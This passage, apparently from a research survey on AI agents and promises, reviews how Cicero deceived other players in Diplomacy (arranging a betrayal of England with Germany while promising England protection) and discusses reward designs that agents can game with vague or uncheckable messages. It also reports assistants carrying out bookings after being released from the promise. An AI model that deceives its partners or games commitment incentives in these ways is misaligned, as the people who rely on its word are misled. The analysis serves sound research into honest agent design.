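Bakhtin and colleagues described Cicero as "largely honest and helpful" to the players it spoke to. Park, Goldstein and colleagues disagreed in *AI Deception* (2023) after reading the transcripts of its games. In one game Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there, and reported back to Germany once England believed it. In another game Cicero, playing Austria, attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement, and explained that it had expected Russia to attack first.

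The second case could be a change of plan. Park and colleagues argue that the first could not, because Cicero had arranged the betrayal with Germany before it reassured England. The order of the messages is strong evidence against an innocent explanation, but it doesn't quite rule one out. Cicero recalculated its plan after each message, so it may briefly have planned to protect England. The language model may also have departed from the plan it was given, as it did in about 7% of the rated messages. Or the plan may have been unable to express the promise, because it listed only one set of orders, while "I'll defend you if anyone invades" depends on what somebody else does. A log of Cicero's plan when it sent each message would help to decide between these explanations.

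Cicero's designers tried to make it honest by matching each message to its plan at the time of sending. Park and colleagues use a different standard, counting a system as deceptive if it systematically produces false beliefs in pursuit of some goal other than truth, regardless of its plan. Cicero could be deceptive in this sense even when every message matches its plan, because its filter favours messages that lead other players to act in ways that benefit Cicero.

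In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) measured how often Cicero broke its commitments. They ran 24 games in which two to four of the seven players were human and Cicero played the rest. A program extracted the moves that each message promised and compared them with the player's final orders. It flagged broken commitments in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to humans, 1.2% of humans' messages to Cicero, and 1.5% of humans' messages to one another. In a test sample, only about half of the flagged messages were actual broken commitments, so the differences are uncertain.

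Cicero also talked much more than the humans. Counting all the flagged messages, it broke 1.3 commitments per seat per game and the humans broke 1.4, so the gap almost disappears. The human players suspected a lie in 14.4% of the messages they got from Cicero and 7.1% of those from other humans. Their suspicions were unreliable, since they correctly identified only five of the lies that other humans admitted telling.

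Wongkamjan and colleagues count a change of plan as deception if the player doesn't mention it, even if the player meant the original promise, because the listener still believes the old message and may act on it. An ally who relies on a sincere promise can still end up with a fleet in the wrong place.

### Updates with notice

A designer can encourage an agent to tell the listener when its plan changes by basing the match bonus on the last message that arrives early enough for the listener to adjust. Suppose the courier announces A and the chance of a blockage is 20%. If it always learns about a blockage before the deadline, it can say "B instead", take B, and still get the bonus. Its deliveries are then worth 9.6 on average, and its partner is always in the right place. If it always learns too late, it keeps to A as before and the average is 8.8. If it learns in time on half of the blocked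 days, the average is 9.2.

Giving an agent a bonus only for following its last message before a deadline lets it respond to early news and holds it to that message afterward. However, the bonus gives the agent no reason to be careful with earlier messages. If a courier sends a careless first message, a partner who sets out early may walk to the wrong road.

A penalty for each update would help, and a natural size for it is the amount the partner loses by adjusting. If the partner loses 1 by changing roads, the courier gains 4 in task value by switching and loses 1 to the penalty, so it updates. If the partner would lose 5, the courier keeps to A. Both choices are best for the two of them together. The penalty also gives the courier a reason to choose its first announcement well.

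Cicero could change its plans without notifying the other players. According to Brown and colleagues, the model that decided when to write, and to whom, used the conversation and the board but not Cicero's plan. An extra rule prompted a message to a player when the initial plan for a turn involved cooperating with them, but a later change of plan did not trigger one. Even if it had, the filter that protected Cicero's attacks would have given "I'm attacking you after all" a bad score. When interests conflict, an agent that gives notice of a change may lose everything it hoped to gain from it.

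### Conditional messages

If the courier can anticipate that A might be blocked, it can say "A, or B if A is blocked". It can then follow its message and earn the bonus every day without losing any task value. When the chance of a blockage is 20%, its total is 9.6 + 5 = 14.6, compared with 13.8 for announcing A and driving into blockages. The message also lets the partner wait in the right place if the partner hears the road news too. Otherwise, the partner knows only that A is more likely.

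However, a vague message can earn the same bonus. "I'll take A or B, whichever is better" is always true and gives the partner no information. If the agent earns λ for taking any action its message permits, permitting another action can never reduce its expected total, so no message has a higher expected total than one that permits every action.

One remedy is to pay less for messages that leave more open. If there are n possible actions and k remain once the listener has applied the stated condition, the bonus could be

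λ · (1 − ln k / ln n)

If there are four routes, a message that names one earns the full bonus, a message that narrows the choice to two earns half, and a message that permits all four earns nothing. The agent therefore can't earn the full bonus by saying "A or B, whichever is better", but it can still avoid committing itself by adding a condition that nobody can check, such as "unless something comes up". The designer would have to give the bonus only when the listener, or whoever awards the bonus, can verify the message's conditions.

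Cicero's designers had a similar problem with their filters for nonsensical messages. Bakhtin and colleagues warn that such filters can reject messages with precise plans and let through bland ones such as "ok", which are unlikely to contain a mistake. They tuned the filters to limit this, and the median length of messages fell by 7.3%. An expert who reviewed a separate filter, which removes messages that don't match the plan, found that it also removed some "generic waffle", so checking for consistency doesn't necessarily favour vague messages.

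Conditional promises also give an agent more to keep track of. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models as assistants in a simulated workplace chat. In each episode the assistant had promised a colleague a conditional action, such as booking a room once the agenda was final. When nobody cancelled the promise, Llama-3.1-8B failed to carry it out in 64% of cases. Qwen3.5-9B failed in only 8%, but it acted too early in 10% of runs across all test conditions. Some of the failures to act came from one task whose request left out necessary information.

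### Charging only when someone relied on the message

A designer could replace the match bonus with a charge for what the listener lost by believing a broken message:

charge = listener's payoff without the message − listener's payoff after relying on it

Suppose the courier's partner would have waited at B, but went to A because of the announcement. If the courier then finds A blocked and takes B, the partner misses the parcel and the penalty is R. Under this design, the courier therefore keeps to A only when R is more than the 4 it gives up by doing so, and never when nobody heard the announcement.

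To set the charge, someone has to estimate what the listener would have done without the message. A listener who wants the courier to come by road A has a reason to exaggerate its own loss. An agent that can only lose by sending messages may stop sending them, so it needs some other reason to do so, such as a share in the listener's success. If the task reward already includes the listener's full loss, a separate charge would count that loss twice.

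### Who may release the agent

If a listener says they no longer need a promised action, the penalty for not taking it should lapse. A bonus for matching actions to earlier messages has no such exception, so an assistant that promised to book Alice a room would still earn the bonus by booking it after she said she no longer needed it.

In a group, the agent also has to know who can release it from a promise. Wei and colleagues give that power to the person who received the promise, anyone that person names, and anyone the operator's policy authorises. Rank alone isn't enough, so Alice's manager cannot cancel the booking unless Alice or the policy authorises it. In 1,440 scripted episodes, they varied who cancelled a promise and how, then checked whether the assistant carried out the promise.

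The models made two opposite mistakes. These are the results when the prompt gave no policy on who may cancel:

| | Acted although the person owed had cancelled | Never acted after a colleague without authority cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69% | – |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 89% |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 0% | 83% |

The 9-billion-parameter model often acknowledged the cancellation and then booked the room anyway when the agenda became final. Wei and colleagues think the model lost track of the cancellation, although its behavior looks like conforming to the original promise. Adding a line that recorded the cancellation cut such errors sharply, which supports their explanation. When they recorded only whom the promise was owed to, Gemma-4-12B carried out 74% of cancelled promises, up from 53%.

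The larger models kept track of the conversation but accepted cancellations from almost anyone. Adding a paragraph that stated who may cancel largely corrected this, raising the share of episodes that gpt-6.1-sol handled correctly from 50% to 81%. Correct handling included telling the person owed when someone else's valid cancellation took effect. Without the paragraph, no model did this in more than 19% of the relevant runs.

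The researchers also let five of the models keep a ledger of their promises. With the ledger but no policy, four of them almost stopped carrying out cancelled promises, but the models often recorded a promise as released when someone with no right to release it said it was. With both the ledger and the policy, gpt-6-luna handled 83% of episodes correctly, up from 49% with the policy alone. The other four models improved by smaller amounts that could be due to chance.

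These experiments tested prompts and records, and did not train any model with a penalty for broken promises. They do suggest that such a penalty would need a record of each promise, the person owed, and whether the promise is still open. Even with that record, someone other than the person who can release the assistant from a promise may be relying on it. If Alice asked for a room and Bob has invited clients to it, Alice can release the assistant, but Bob will be left without a room.

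### Contracts with agreed payments

Agents can agree in advance to transfer reward between them, so that a designer doesn't have to estimate the listener's loss. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) describes a system in which one learning agent proposes a contract that sets these transfers according to what the agents do. Any agent can refuse it. If all accept, they can still take any action, but the transfers change how much reward each action brings them.

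Take the prisoner's dilemma from earlier, with 3 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 5 and 0 if only one defects. Suppose the contract makes a defector pay the other player 2.5. If both defect, the payments cancel:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 3, 3 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| Defects | 2.5, 2.5 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating is now better whatever the partner does. Both agents should sign, since they get 3 each with the contract and 1 each without it. Truthfully announcing defection defeated the match bonus, but it gains an agent nothing here because the payment depends on whether the agent defects, not on whether it breaks an announcement.

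Christoffersen and colleagues prove a general version of this. If every agent can observe the whole situation and everyone's actions, and contracts can attach large enough payments to any action in any situation, self-interested agents in equilibrium will maximise their combined reward. In this equilibrium, each agent's choices must be best for it at every point in the game, which rules out empty threats.

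The agents may split the total very unequally. In the example, the contract raises the total from 2 to 6. The agent that proposes it can demand a signing fee of almost 2, so it ends up with nearly 5 and the other agent gets barely more than the 1 it would get by refusing. In the proof's equilibrium, the proposer takes the entire gain.

The researchers also trained agents in simulated games. In one game, Cleanup, apples grow only if someone cleans a polluted river, but agents earn reward only for eating apples. A contract can pay an agent for each square it cleans. With a training method designed for contracts, agents in Cleanup and in a game about harvesting a shared resource did about as well as, or better than, a single controller that chose everyone's actions, after a fixed amount of training. A payment can persuade an agent to do a job that brings it no direct benefit, whereas the Diplomacy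 agents of Kramár and colleagues could agree only on moves, so each side had to gain from the moves themselves.

In this system an agent can't break a contract, because the payments happen automatically. For the courier, the contract could say that it pays its partner an amount R if it doesn't arrive by the announced route. If that route is blocked and R is below 4, the courier would switch routes and compensate its partner. This avoids forcing the courier down a blocked road, but somebody has to observe which route it took and enforce the payment.

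Writing terms for every possible action can also take a lot of work. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) propose a single agreement, made before play, in which each agent gives the others a fixed share of its future rewards. In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose each player keeps a fraction k of its reward and gives the rest to the other. If the partner cooperates, cooperating earns 3 and defecting earns 5k, so k must be at most 0.6 to remove the reason to defect. If the partner defects, the limit is 0.8. Each player can therefore keep up to 60% of its reward and have no reason to defect. In some games with many players, Willis and colleagues find that agents would have to share almost all of their rewards.

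### Matching designs to situations

In this table, a supervisor who uses the messages to predict the agent counts as someone who relies on them.

| Does news arrive after the message? | Does anyone rely on the message? | Do interests conflict? | Suitable design | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes or no | No | Write the message from a finished plan | Experiment: experts rated Cicero's messages as more consistent with its plans |
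| Yes | No | Yes or no | Reward only the messages | Argument, with related experiments on models' explanations |
| Yes | Yes, and the listener can adjust in time | No | Updates with notice, and a charge for each update | Argument |
| Yes | Yes, and the listener sees the same news | No | Conditional messages, with less pay for vaguer ones | Argument |
| Yes | Yes, and the listener can't adjust | No | Charge for reliance, with a rule for release | Argument for the charge, experiment for the release rule |
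| Yes or no | Yes | Yes | Contract with agreed payments | Mathematical proof, and experiments with learning agents |
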